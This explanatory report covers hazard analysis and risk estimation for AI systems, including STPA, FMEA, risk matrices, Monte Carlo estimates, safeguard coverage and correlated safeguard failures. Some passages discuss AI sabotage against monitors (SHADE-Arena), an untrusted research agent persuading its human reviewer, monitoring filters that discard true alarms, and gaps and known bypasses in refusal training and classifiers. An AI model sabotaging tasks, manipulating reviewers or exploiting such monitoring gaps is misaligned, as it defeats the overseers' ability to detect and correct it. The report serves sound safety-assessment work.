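Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to find hazards, but none described a systematic method. He then applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The agent may or may not be trustworthy, and monitoring software and human reviewers are supposed to stop it from leaking confidential material.

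Mylius drew the control structure, including teams and individuals as well as software, and listed the unsafe control actions. He traced four of them to their causes, several of which were human or organisational. Security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down while managers were pressing for results. The system under review might be able to persuade its human reviewer. One cause was technical, as nothing confirmed that a certain command had taken effect. Mylius argues that a safety case which addressed these points would give more assurance than the sketch. The lack of authority shows how harm can occur without any component failing, since a shutdown procedure can work as designed and still come too late if nobody is in a position to order it.

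The trial is weak evidence that STPA beats less structured methods. The deployment was theoretical, and Mylius worked through one of six losses, one of 18 hazards and four unsafe control actions, which he chose as illustrations. He assumed that an earlier threat model had already supplied the 18 hazards, so he used STPA only to find causes of known hazards. He compared his results with a sketch that was never meant to be exhaustive, and no second team spent the same time on the problem with another method. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

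He recommends a pilot in which one or two people at a developer analyse one threat and record the effort involved and any hazards that existing methods had missed. The effort may be modest. In a Google pilot he cites, two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and catching these at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

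### Models without a fixed use

All these methods need a description of the system and its purpose. The dosing tool has one, but a general-purpose language model does not, because its users decide its purpose each time they type a request.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that it is unclear which hazards a frontier developer should list and who should decide. One influential proposal considers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, which is a well-known hazard, would then count as a hazard only when the damage is expected to pass that threshold. Under the ISO definitions, it is a hazard at any severity. A developer may still choose to analyse only catastrophes, but should record that choice as an exclusion. Otherwise lesser harms, such as the psychological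 effects of a model that flatters its users, are left out of the analysis without anyone having judged them acceptable.

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that adapting a general model to one medical task does not solve the problem. Under EU medical device law, manufacturers are expected to work forward from the intended use to its risks. Their example is a language model that helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads the patient's notes and a chest X-ray, then types a question.

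According to Onitiu and colleagues, users' questions can create hazards by widening what an AI system is used for. If one doctor asks for a report on signs of lung cancer and another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess, the product is now diagnosing lung disease in general. The manufacturer's safeguards can also create hazards. If the model invents symptoms, the manufacturer might train it on corrections from human reviewers. Reviewers can penalise obvious falsehoods, but the model may still invent a plausible symptom that the patient does not have. The extra training also makes the model better at tasks outside its stated use. After release, the manufacturer will struggle to tell a malfunction from ordinary variation in the answers, or to decide which new uses the original risk analysis covers.

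Their "backward" order starts from what the model can do. The manufacturer explores a broad type of task, such as answering medical questions, and asks what uses could arise. It then works out which questions the model can handle and how users need to phrase them. It records which errors each safeguard reduces and which remain, and plans how to monitor those that no safeguard removes, such as invented facts. The manufacturer uses these findings to write the statement of intended use. The maker of the lung cancer tool would try the abscess question before release, and either validate the tool for that question or block the question.

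This is good advice on where to look for hazards, but the paper probably overstates how badly the forward order fails. Manufacturers must already consider foreseeable misuse and revise the intended use when they learn something new, so a careful one could reach the abscess question that way. Onitiu and colleagues present the backward order as a complement to the existing process. They also worry that a model will pick up new uses by learning after release. A model with fixed weights does not learn from its users, although they may start asking it new things. The paper argues from a hypothetical product and does not test whether the backward order finds more hazards. The backward order also requires information about the underlying model that a medical manufacturer may not be able to get from the developer.

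### Estimating how much a list misses

Nobody can verify before release that a hazard list is complete. The basic reason is that some kinds of failure appear only through incidents, often years later (Siddique, 2026, *The Competence Shadow*). But two independent lists allow a rough estimate of how much is missing.

The teams at the warfarin service found 61 and 72 risks, and fewer than half of the risks on each list were also on the other. If a partial match counts as half, the team with 72 had found 37% of the other team's risks. If it had also found 37% of all the risks, the total would be 72 ÷ 0.37, or about 195. Potts and colleagues used a refined version of this calculation, which ecologists use to count animals from repeated captures, and got 190. The two lists together held about 110 different risks, so around 80 would have been on neither.

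The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that all risks were equally easy to find. But obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. The teams also shared a diagram and facilitators, and neither mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. The estimate can also be too high if the teams describe the same risk in different words and the person comparing the lists misses the match. The two researchers who compared these lists agreed only moderately at first.

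The study also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the team, especially as one team had six hours and the other had two. The team clearly matters, though. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and only a few risks appeared on both lists.

### What language models add

Language models can lengthen a list of hazards with little effort. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on an AI system that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the system in two studies, which found 68 and 290 failure modes. Four language models then produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that the earlier studies did not contain. The three that the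 experts rated highest all concerned unclear responsibilities, such as nobody being assigned to check the outlines that the AI draws on a scan.

The count of 79 overstates the gain. Only those three passed the study's threshold for high risk. In the top one, staff skip a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to an entry in an earlier study. They also did not compare the results with those of a fresh human team, so some of the 79 may have come simply from looking again.

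Asking several models is a poor substitute for asking several teams. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, asked five models for ten risks each of using AI in lung procedures. The 50 answers fell into eight areas. All five models raised five of the areas, and four models raised each of the other three. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so they can share the same gaps. This makes the high overlap weaker evidence that almost nothing was missing than the logic of the warfarin estimate would imply. Informed consent, for example, was not an area of its own. Every model mentioned that clinicians might lose their skills, but none ranked this above third. Specialists in an earlier survey had made it their top research priority.

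A structured method can stop a model from skipping questions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes every control action and creates a blank for each of STPA's four ways it can be unsafe. The model must fill in each blank or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the model also draws up the control structure. If it leaves out a pharmacist, for example, the tool will create no blanks for the pharmacist's actions, and the finished analysis will still look complete.

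The entries also need checking. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine frontier models on hazards from unintended drive force in cars. The models wrote plausible hazard descriptions but classified the risks unreliably. They often omitted relevant details of the driving situation.

Siddique warns that people who start from an AI-made list of hazards will spend most of their time checking it and too little looking for what it missed. The paper is theoretical, and its figure of 60 to 70% of effort spent on checking is an estimate. As a simple precaution, people and the model should still make their lists separately, and a lead analyst should then merge them.

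### What can be shown instead of completeness

A team that keeps a log can show how it searched for hazards, what each search found and what it left out. Using more than one method helps because each has its own blind spots, as FMEA does with the standing order. Using separate teams also helps if they do not see each other's lists until both have finished. An outside reviewer can serve as another team. Reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, for example, did their own analysis of pathways to harm.

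Past incidents and other people's analyses can reveal hazards that neither team imagined. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a prototype database that pools failure modes from several FMEA studies, so that a department can compare its own list with them. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), which uses voluntary aviation reports, cautions that incident reports favour hazards that people noticed and survived. Catastrophes are therefore under-represented, and failing to find one in such a database is weak grounds for leaving it off the list.

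An analyst can also check that the parts of an analysis connect, which catches mistakes even in expert work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) found one in a radiation therapy example in the *STPA Handbook*, the method's standard guide. The example lists needless exposure of a non-patient as a hazard and injury to a non-patient as a loss, but does not link them.

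Claims about coverage should closely match what the analysts did. Hagiwara and colleagues accept that no analysis can guarantee completeness, but they also say their method ensures coverage of "the full space" of relevant failures between clinician and AI. A claim that they had examined five named control actions in four ways each would have been easier to defend.

Exclusions need the same precision. Potts and colleagues advise teams to record the issues that fall outside the scope and review them regularly, in case the scope should change. For the dosing tool, an invented statement in the log might read:

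"Two teams worked separately, one using FMEA and the other STPA. The FMEA team found 40 hazards and the STPA team found 36, with 24 in common. The log contains all 52 distinct hazards, plus three from the hospital's incident reports for 2021 to 2026. We excluded use on children, because the tool rejects patients under 18, and attacks on the hospital network, because the security team's log covers them. We will review both exclusions in June 2027."

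These figures give an estimated total of 40 × 36 ÷ 24 = 60 hazards, of which the two teams missed about eight. The true total is probably higher, for the same reason as at the warfarin service. The hospital should therefore expect to add entries once the tool is in use.

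## Rating a hazard: severity, probability and the limits of both

The severity and the probability in a rating must refer to the same harm. The table splits an overdose from the dosing tool into three outcomes and uses the earlier figure of ten overdoses a year before safeguards. The shares of overdoses that end in bruising and in death are also invented.

| Harm | P1: patient receives an overdose | P2: the overdose causes this harm | Expected rate at 100,000 recommendations a year |
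|---|---|---|---|
| Bruising | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | Five a year |
| Serious bleed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | One in two years |
| Fatal bleed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 | One in forty years |

An analyst who combines the severity in the last row with the probability in the first will record five deaths a year. Rating the overdose only by its most common outcome leaves the deaths out. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, acknowledges that it can be hard to choose which pair of severity and probability to use when one event has many possible outcomes. Giving each outcome its own row avoids the choice but makes the log longer.

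The split into P1 and P2 is useful because the two numbers come from different evidence. Software tests and audits of staff can show how often a patient is about to receive a wrong dose. The supplier's engineers are poorly placed to judge how that dose would then affect the patient, because that is a medical question.

### P1 and P2 in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In 2024 they could press a button to send the notes of a visit, with the patient's identity removed, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and get advice back. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024.

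The physicians found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 responses (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. They classed 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. Clinicians adopted 25 of the 115 in full and 42 in part, so 67 (58%) reached the final notes. If a harmful recommendation in the final notes counts as the hazardous situation, then

P1 = 7.8% × 58% = 4.6%.

Follow-up found no adverse outcome in any of these patients, but with only 67 cases, the 95% upper limit on P2 is still about 4.4%. Multiplying that by P1 gives an upper limit on harm of about 0.2% of consultations. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations that quarter, so the finding is consistent with harm to up to about 73 patients, though the true number could be far lower.

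The limit also assumes that the follow-up would have found any harm. Penda's own quality team followed up by checking patients' records and the company's incident reports. A patient who got worse and went to another clinic might appear in neither. If the follow-up found only 40% of harms, the limit on P2 would rise to 11% and the limit on harm to 0.5%. The 40% is a guess, but a reasonable one, because *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a later study at Penda, lacked outcome data for about 60% of patients, even though the company routinely calls patients after a visit.

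P1 is also uncertain, because it depends on what the reviewers call harmful. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team had audited 100 early cases from the same version of the tool and found no unsafe responses. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by that team's standard, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been about one in 3,000. Either the tool changed or, more likely, the two groups applied different standards.

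The physicians also differed among themselves. All had passed a calibration exercise on 30 records, yet one evaluator accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns. A later audit found that many of the 37 were judgement calls. Most involved an omission, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Such cases add to P1 even though the error did not start with the tool.

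### The risks the tool removed

In 547 consultations (37%), the physicians also found safety concerns in the notes that clinicians had written before asking for advice. After the advice, clinicians removed the risk in 67 of these and reduced it in another 51, although the abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated. So the tool helped to lower a risk in 118 consultations, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 consultations.

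This comparison only weakly favours the tool. A trivial correction counts as much as a dangerous prescription, and there was no comparison group to show whether some clinicians would have corrected their notes anyway.

Agweyu and colleagues are more troubled by how often clinicians took the advice. Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice, but only 22% of the advice that could have lowered an existing risk. Part of this gap may come from how the cases were counted. When the model's advice agreed with a mistake already in the notes, it counted as adopted if the clinician left the mistake there, but good advice counted only if the clinician changed something.

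In a hazard log, the 118 belong with the benefits, which the manufacturer or hospital weighs at the final judgement. They should not be subtracted from the 67, because that would hide the hazard and because the patients who gained were not the ones exposed to the bad advice.

### Later results from the same clinics

In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version, which checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Physicians identified these errors from the notes, and they often disagreed. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether an error was present was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

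Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and lost track of fewer than 1%. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool but was not statistically significant.

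Independent reviewers attributed none of the hospital admissions or deaths to the tool. Zero such events among the 4,693 patients analysed in the tool's group would put the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at about one in 1,600 patients. This limit is tighter than the one in 500 from 2024 and is based on better follow-up. However, it covers only serious events and relies on the reviewers to recognise the tool's part in them. The abstract describes the tool as safe, but a log entry would be better based on the discussion, which cautions against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

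The trial's experts also rated 1,000 responses that had raised a red alert, and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe. This 4.2% rate does not show a fall from 7.8%, because red alerts are a selected group of responses. Both versions ran on GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. A hospital with a newer model can reuse the method but needs its own counts.

### The risk matrix

Many hazard logs, like the hospital's, use ratings from a *risk matrix* rather than calculated rates. Some matrices use colours instead of numbers, from green for the lowest risks to red for the highest. The bands of likelihood and severity can be wide. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) gives the five likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

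The best-known criticism is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. For example, a cell might cover probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 and injuries to between one and ten people. The expected number of injuries within that cell ranges from 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 to 0.1 × 10 = 1, a thousandfold difference, so a safeguard could remove 99.9% of the risk without changing the rating.

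A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains why with three rules that a sensible matrix should follow:

- Every red risk is larger than every green one.
- A gradual increase in likelihood and severity never jumps from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Risks of equal size get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

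Only one way of colouring a three-by-three grid with three colours obeys all three rules. Cells with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity are green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the rest are yellow.

Even this pattern can rank hazards wrongly. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds. A hazard with probability 0.3 and severity 0.9 is green, with a risk of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.4 is yellow, though its risk is only 0.16. Redrawing the grid cannot fix this, because lines of equal risk slope across it while the edges of the cells are vertical and horizontal.

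The errors are worst when, as is common, the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare. For example, a two-by-two matrix might rate a risk "low" if probability and severity are both under 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. If the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard on the list, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. A hazard with probability 0.35 and severity 0.4 is rated low, though its risk (probability times severity) is 0.14, while one with probability 0.15 and severity 0.6 is rated medium with a risk of only 0.09. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because a manager would do better by choosing at random than by following the matrix.

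Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example that applies an American military matrix to two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the matrix rates the first leak medium and the second high. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

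The matrix is only part of the reason the order is wrong, since an analyst who rated a week's leakage instead of a single spill would get it right. The ranking also depends heavily on the unit being rated. MOD warns of "accident splitting", in which dividing one hazard into several makes each seem smaller. If the hospital logged overdoses from old weights, misread units and model errors as three hazards, each might drop a likelihood band even though patients were no safer.

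### Arithmetic on ratings

Some methods turn the ratings into numbers and multiply them. In FMEA, the method that works upward from failures, analysts commonly score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. The product is the *risk priority number*. A fatal failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a failure that is moderate on all three scales scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and ranks above it.

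Krisper objects that such scores are only rankings. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores gives a result with no clear meaning. Scores can work if they stand for real quantities. MOD reproduces a scheme from shipping in which the analyst adds the frequency and severity scores, and the total can be read as the logarithm of the risk. If each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the frequency by the severity.

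### Matrices as a means of sorting

Defenders of the matrix mostly accept these points and recommend it for more limited uses. MOD recommends it early in a project as a "coarse sift" to pick out the hazards that deserve detailed analysis. Later, it can help decide how senior a manager must be to approve each hazard. Non-specialists understand the matrix quickly, and a team can draw it before anyone has good data. MOD also says it is not suitable for judging absolute risk, adding up the risk from many hazards, or checking whether a system meets a numerical target.

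This defence holds if the grid reliably separates the largest risks from the smallest. A team with 150 hazards and time to study only 20 has to choose, and a few mistakes between neighbouring ratings will do limited damage if somebody checks the borderline cases. But many matrices would not meet even this condition. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers examined in a review of the industry's matrices assigned colours inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

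The defence also doesn't cover the way many logs use the ratings. In the hospital's sample entry, the rating of 2 helped to justify accepting the risk, even though the pharmacists' catch rate showed that the tool missed its numerical limit. MOD advises against this use. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent working out how accidents could happen and whether the critical safeguards are reliable.

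Teams that keep the matrix can make it less misleading. Sutherland and colleagues tested several designs on 2,699 people in two online experiments about floods. A matrix was not always easier to understand than a short paragraph. People compared risks better when labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 replaced 1 to 5, because the new labels showed how steeply the scale rose. MOD suggests error bars for uncertain ratings. It also warns that experts who know the matrix may lean, perhaps unconsciously, towards estimates that attract less scrutiny, so it makes sense to ask for their numbers before showing them the matrix.

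### When nobody knows the probability

For many AI hazards, there is no data on how often the event occurs, so its probability can't be estimated. The simplest response is to assume that the event happens and rate only what follows. Makers of medical software often treat bugs this way, because a bug produces the same error whenever its conditions arise and nobody can predict how often that will happen. For the dosing tool, the analyst would assume that the wrong dose appears on the screen, then ask who would catch it and how badly the patient could be hurt.

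Claude's 18% success rate in SHADE-Arena is a figure of this kind, because the test assumes that the model attempts sabotage. It can help a developer decide whether its monitor is good enough, but the developer should record the assumption beside the figure in the log. The method also has a drawback: it ranks all hazards of the same severity equally, so a safeguard that makes the event rarer does not improve a hazard's rating.

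A range keeps more information. If the chance that Claude attempts sabotage is between one in a billion and one in 10,000 per task (invented figures), and 18% of attempts succeed, then the chance of successful sabotage is between about one in 5.6 billion and one in 56,000 per task. This range is too wide to support much of a conclusion, but it shows that the main uncertainty is how likely Claude is to attempt sabotage, so measuring the 18% more precisely would barely narrow the range.

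Krisper recommends replacing matrices altogether with ranges of this kind, combined by *Monte Carlo simulation*. An invented example for a frontier developer shows how this works. Suppose the developer wants to know how much extra damage cybercriminals could do with its model. It estimates that:

- between 10 and 100 criminal groups would use the model each year;
- the model would raise each group's yearly chance of a successful attack by 1 to 4 percentage points;
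- a successful attack would cost its victims $1 million to $50 million.

Multiplying the three low ends gives expected damage of $0.1 million a year, and multiplying the high ends gives $200 million. Both results are improbable, because all three quantities would have to be extreme together. A simulation draws one value at random for each quantity, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, values near its middle (on a logarithmic scale) are most likely, and the three quantities are independent, then 90% of the results fall between about $0.4 million and $48 million. The median is $4.5 million, but the average is nearly $13 million because a few very large results raise it.

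The developer can plot the results as a *loss exceedance curve*, which gives the chance that damage will exceed any chosen amount. Here the chance of exceeding $50 million is about one in twenty. The developer can also see that about two-thirds of the spread in the results comes from the cost of an attack, so better data on past attacks would help more than a better count of criminals.

The inputs to the simulation are still guesses. The assumption of independence is doubtful, for instance, since a model that makes attacks easier would probably also lead more groups to attempt them. But a critic can dispute this estimate much more easily than a yellow square, by challenging that assumption or by replacing the 4 percentage points with 10 and running the simulation again.

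The ranges often have to come from experts. A careful team asks each expert separately, so that the most senior or most confident one does not set the answer for everyone. It asks for a low value, a high value and a best guess, then lets the experts read one another's reasons and revise their answers. It can also test them on questions with known answers to check whether their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time.

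Experts may still disagree by large factors, and the result then depends on how the team combines their estimates. Suppose three experts put a probability at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,700, which mostly reflects the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 1 in 10,000. There are arguments for both, so the log should give all three estimates and the average the team used.

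### What "very low" means

Many ratings are only words, and readers translate them into very different numbers. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) cites research by Budescu and colleagues, who found that interpretations can vary hugely even when people receive guidelines on what the terms mean. Defining the terms in an appendix is therefore a weak remedy.

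Some definitions are unclear. Krisper gives an example from the car industry's safety standard, which classifies dangerous situations by how often drivers meet them. One class covers situations that occur "a few times a year for the great majority of drivers", and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that occurs eight times a year could go in either class. Krisper estimates that moving one class down can halve the work of developing the product.

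Anthropic's rating of sabotage risk, "very low but not negligible", raises the same difficulty with more at stake. The National Risk Register puts everything below 1 in 500 in its bottom band, so one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 600 and another 1 in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 people, the first estimate implies about 17 expected deaths and the second implies 0.01. Both readers could accept Anthropic's wording without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,600. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the probability is per year or over the whole life of the model.

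A numerical range shows how imprecise a probability estimate is, which an adjective does less well. Companies understandably prefer words, because a number suggests precision that nobody has and journalists will quote it without its caveats. But journalists drop the caveats from "very low" just as easily, as the coverage of Anthropic's report showed.

The safest practice is to put the number next to the word every time. For the dosing tool, the hospital could replace "Very Low" with "Very low: one serious bleed in 10 to 40 years at 100,000 recommendations a year, with the hard limit and pharmacist's check in place". The range is invented, but a reader would see from it that the rate could be worse than the hospital's limit of one in twenty years.

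## Adding safeguards and calculating what remains

The reliability of the hospital's estimate of one serious bleed every 10 to 40 years depends on what kinds of safeguards the hard limit and the pharmacist's check are, how much prescribing they cover, and whether they miss the same overdoses.

### The order of preference

ISO 14971 follows the same order as ISO/IEC: safer design, then protective measures, then information for users. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* uses physical examples, such as a single-use device that can't be reused, a cover against electric shock and a high-voltage warning. For a general-purpose AI model, the three levels might look like this.

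| Level | What the safeguard has to achieve | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe design | The hazardous situation cannot arise | An AI agent has no access to the payment system, so it cannot misdirect a payment | Somebody later grants the access |
| Protective measure | Something stops the event without relying on the user | A *classifier*, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers, blocks the dangerous ones | It misses some, or does not run |
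| Information and training | A person behaves differently | A notice tells users to check the model's references | Users ignore it |

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a protective measure rather than a design change, even though it alters the model itself, because the hazardous situation can still occur. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from February, there are widely known ways around the refusals of most current models. Removing dangerous material from the training data comes closer to safe design. Anthropic has removed some, though it thinks a sophisticated attacker who obtained the model itself could plausibly undo the effect.

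GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* surveys five practices at frontier developers: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. Evaluations remove no risk by themselves, so a hazard log should credit them only for the risk removed by what the developer does about the results.

The distinction between levels is also unclear when a machine alerts a person. BSI counts alarms as protective measures, while the Johner Institute classes a pop-up warning about two interacting medicines as information. A practical test is whether the harm would still occur if nobody responded. If an overdose would still go ahead, for example, the alert should be credited only as a warning.

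### Why warnings and human review earn the least credit

A warning works only if the user notices it, acts on it and makes the right correction. Suppose the dosing tool asks the prescriber to check kidney function before signing. If 60% of prescribers notice the line, half of those make the check, and 90% of the checks lead to the right correction, the warning stops 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27% of the overdoses it concerns. The figures are invented, but multiplying several such probabilities quickly gives a small number. The Johner Institute rejects the idea that information no longer counts as a safeguard at all, and a 27% reduction is worth having. But closing a log entry once "user warned" is recorded implies near-total protection, which is far more than the warning provides in this example.

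Human review is usually stronger than a warning, because checking is the reviewer's job. It has no level of its own in the ranking, and it shares a warning's main weakness of depending on somebody's attention. In the dosing example, the hard limit leaves two overdoses among almost 100,000 orders a year. The pharmacists therefore confirm about 50,000 sound orders for every dangerous one, and they are unlikely to read the last as carefully as the first. The clinicians in Nairobi adopted more than half of their tool's harmful advice, even with the patient in front of them.

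AI developers also face the problem that people can read only a small fraction of what the models do. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's account of how it monitors its staff's use of Claude. AI monitors read a large amount of this work. A second automatic filter then cuts the false alarms roughly 185-fold to leave a number people can handle, and researchers examine about 50 records a week. In two of Anthropic's tests, the filter also discarded most of the true alarms. A log that credits "expert human review" in such a system should use the catch rate of the whole chain, since the experts never see what the filter discards.

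### Coverage

Let *c* be a safeguard's *coverage*, the share of the relevant use on which it operates, and *e* its effectiveness, the share of harmful events it stops there. Events outside its coverage all get through, and they make up 1 − *c* of the total. Within its coverage, a share 1 − *e* gets through. The fraction of the initial risk that remains is therefore

(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *e*) = 1 − *c·e*.

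| Coverage | *e* = 90% | *e* = 99% | *e* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 5.95% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 28% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

With full coverage, a safeguard that stops 99% of events leaves 1% of the risk. At 95% coverage, the same safeguard leaves about 6%, most of it from the 5% of use that it doesn't cover. Improving the safeguard tenfold, so that it misses only one event in 1,000, would reduce the remaining risk to about 5%, while extending its coverage to 99% would reduce it to about 2%. Engineers tend to work on effectiveness (*e*) because it is the interesting problem and the one that tests measure, but past a certain point almost all the remaining risk comes from gaps in coverage (*c*).

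The hospital estimated one serious bleed in about eighteen years by assuming that a pharmacist checks every order. Suppose instead that pharmacists work only in the daytime and see 70% of orders. The hard limit alone leaves 0.1 serious bleeds a year. If pharmacists still catch 45% of the remaining overdoses in the orders they see, the rate falls to 0.1 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.45) = 0.0685 a year. That is one bleed in less than fifteen years, well outside the limit of one in twenty.

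In the formula, *c* has to be the share of harmful events that fall within coverage, but people often use the share of traffic instead. If a classifier runs on 95% of requests but half of the dangerous ones arrive in the other 5%, then *c* is 0.5 and more than half the risk remains. Using the share of traffic can also make *c* too low. In its February report, Anthropic disclosed that it exempts some vetted users from its classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. If the vetting works, those users reduce *c* by less than their share of the traffic.

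The formula also treats every event as separate, which suits overdoses better than long projects. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need help over weeks or months. On that assumption, a classifier that is down for scattered hours matters less than the formula implies, and a place where it never runs matters more. The company had earlier predicted that well-known, highly effective ways past its classifiers would exist on one day in every five to ten, or fewer. Read straight into the formula, one day in five would leave at least 20% of the risk. Anthropic could still call the risk low because it thought that brief access was of little use, though it admits that it cannot be confident of this. (By February, it knew of no such method that had become public.)

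Random gaps are also less harmful than fixed ones for detecting a pattern. One of Anthropic's internal monitors reads a 25% sample of certain steps where a coding agent might take a consequential action. If the sample is random and the monitor recognises misbehaviour when it reads it, an agent that misbehaves in ten such steps has a 94% chance of being caught at least once, since 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94. If the same 25% coverage came from watching one department and ignoring three, the monitor would never detect anything in those three.

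### Layers that fail together

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by pointing to the next, but how much the second one helps depends on whether it misses the same events as the first. If each safeguard misses 1% of events and their failures are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of events. If half of the events that pass the first safeguard also pass the second, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% get through, fifty times as many, although each safeguard still misses only 1% when tested alone.

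Calculating the remaining risk requires the second layer's miss rate on the events that the first layer missed. The hospital's audit happened to measure this, because the pharmacists' 45 catches came from the 100 test overdoses that the hard limit had missed. Overdoses small enough to pass the limit are also less obvious. Had the hospital tested the pharmacists on all 500, they might have caught the 400 large overdoses as well, for a catch rate of 445 in 500, or 89%. Treating the two layers as independent would then have given 0.2 × 0.11 = 2.2% of overdoses reaching patients, when the true figure is 55 in 500, or 11%.

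The failures of safeguards in AI systems can be expected to overlap for many reasons. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably make errors on the same requests. A model that monitors another version of itself may share that version's blind spots. Some safeguards also run on the same software, so one wrong setting can disable them all. Testing each safeguard separately in the laboratory would not reveal this problem.

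The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun exploring ways to estimate residual risk from tests of safeguards, both individually and in combination. Until these methods mature, an analyst without data on how much the safeguards' failures overlap can at least calculate a low and a high figure. When two layers each miss 1%, 0.01% gets through both if their failures are independent, and 1% if the second layer stops nothing that the first one missed. If the risk is acceptable only at the lower figure, the analyst should record in the log that this judgment assumes independence.

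### The gap in Anthropic's classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic began running classifiers on its most capable models to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in this safeguard, which the company disclosed in a risk report on 14 August 2026. Until April 2026, the classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had produced about 133 million exchanges there. Flagged traffic from the platforms also went unrecorded, so the records that might have exposed the gap were missing as well as the blocking.

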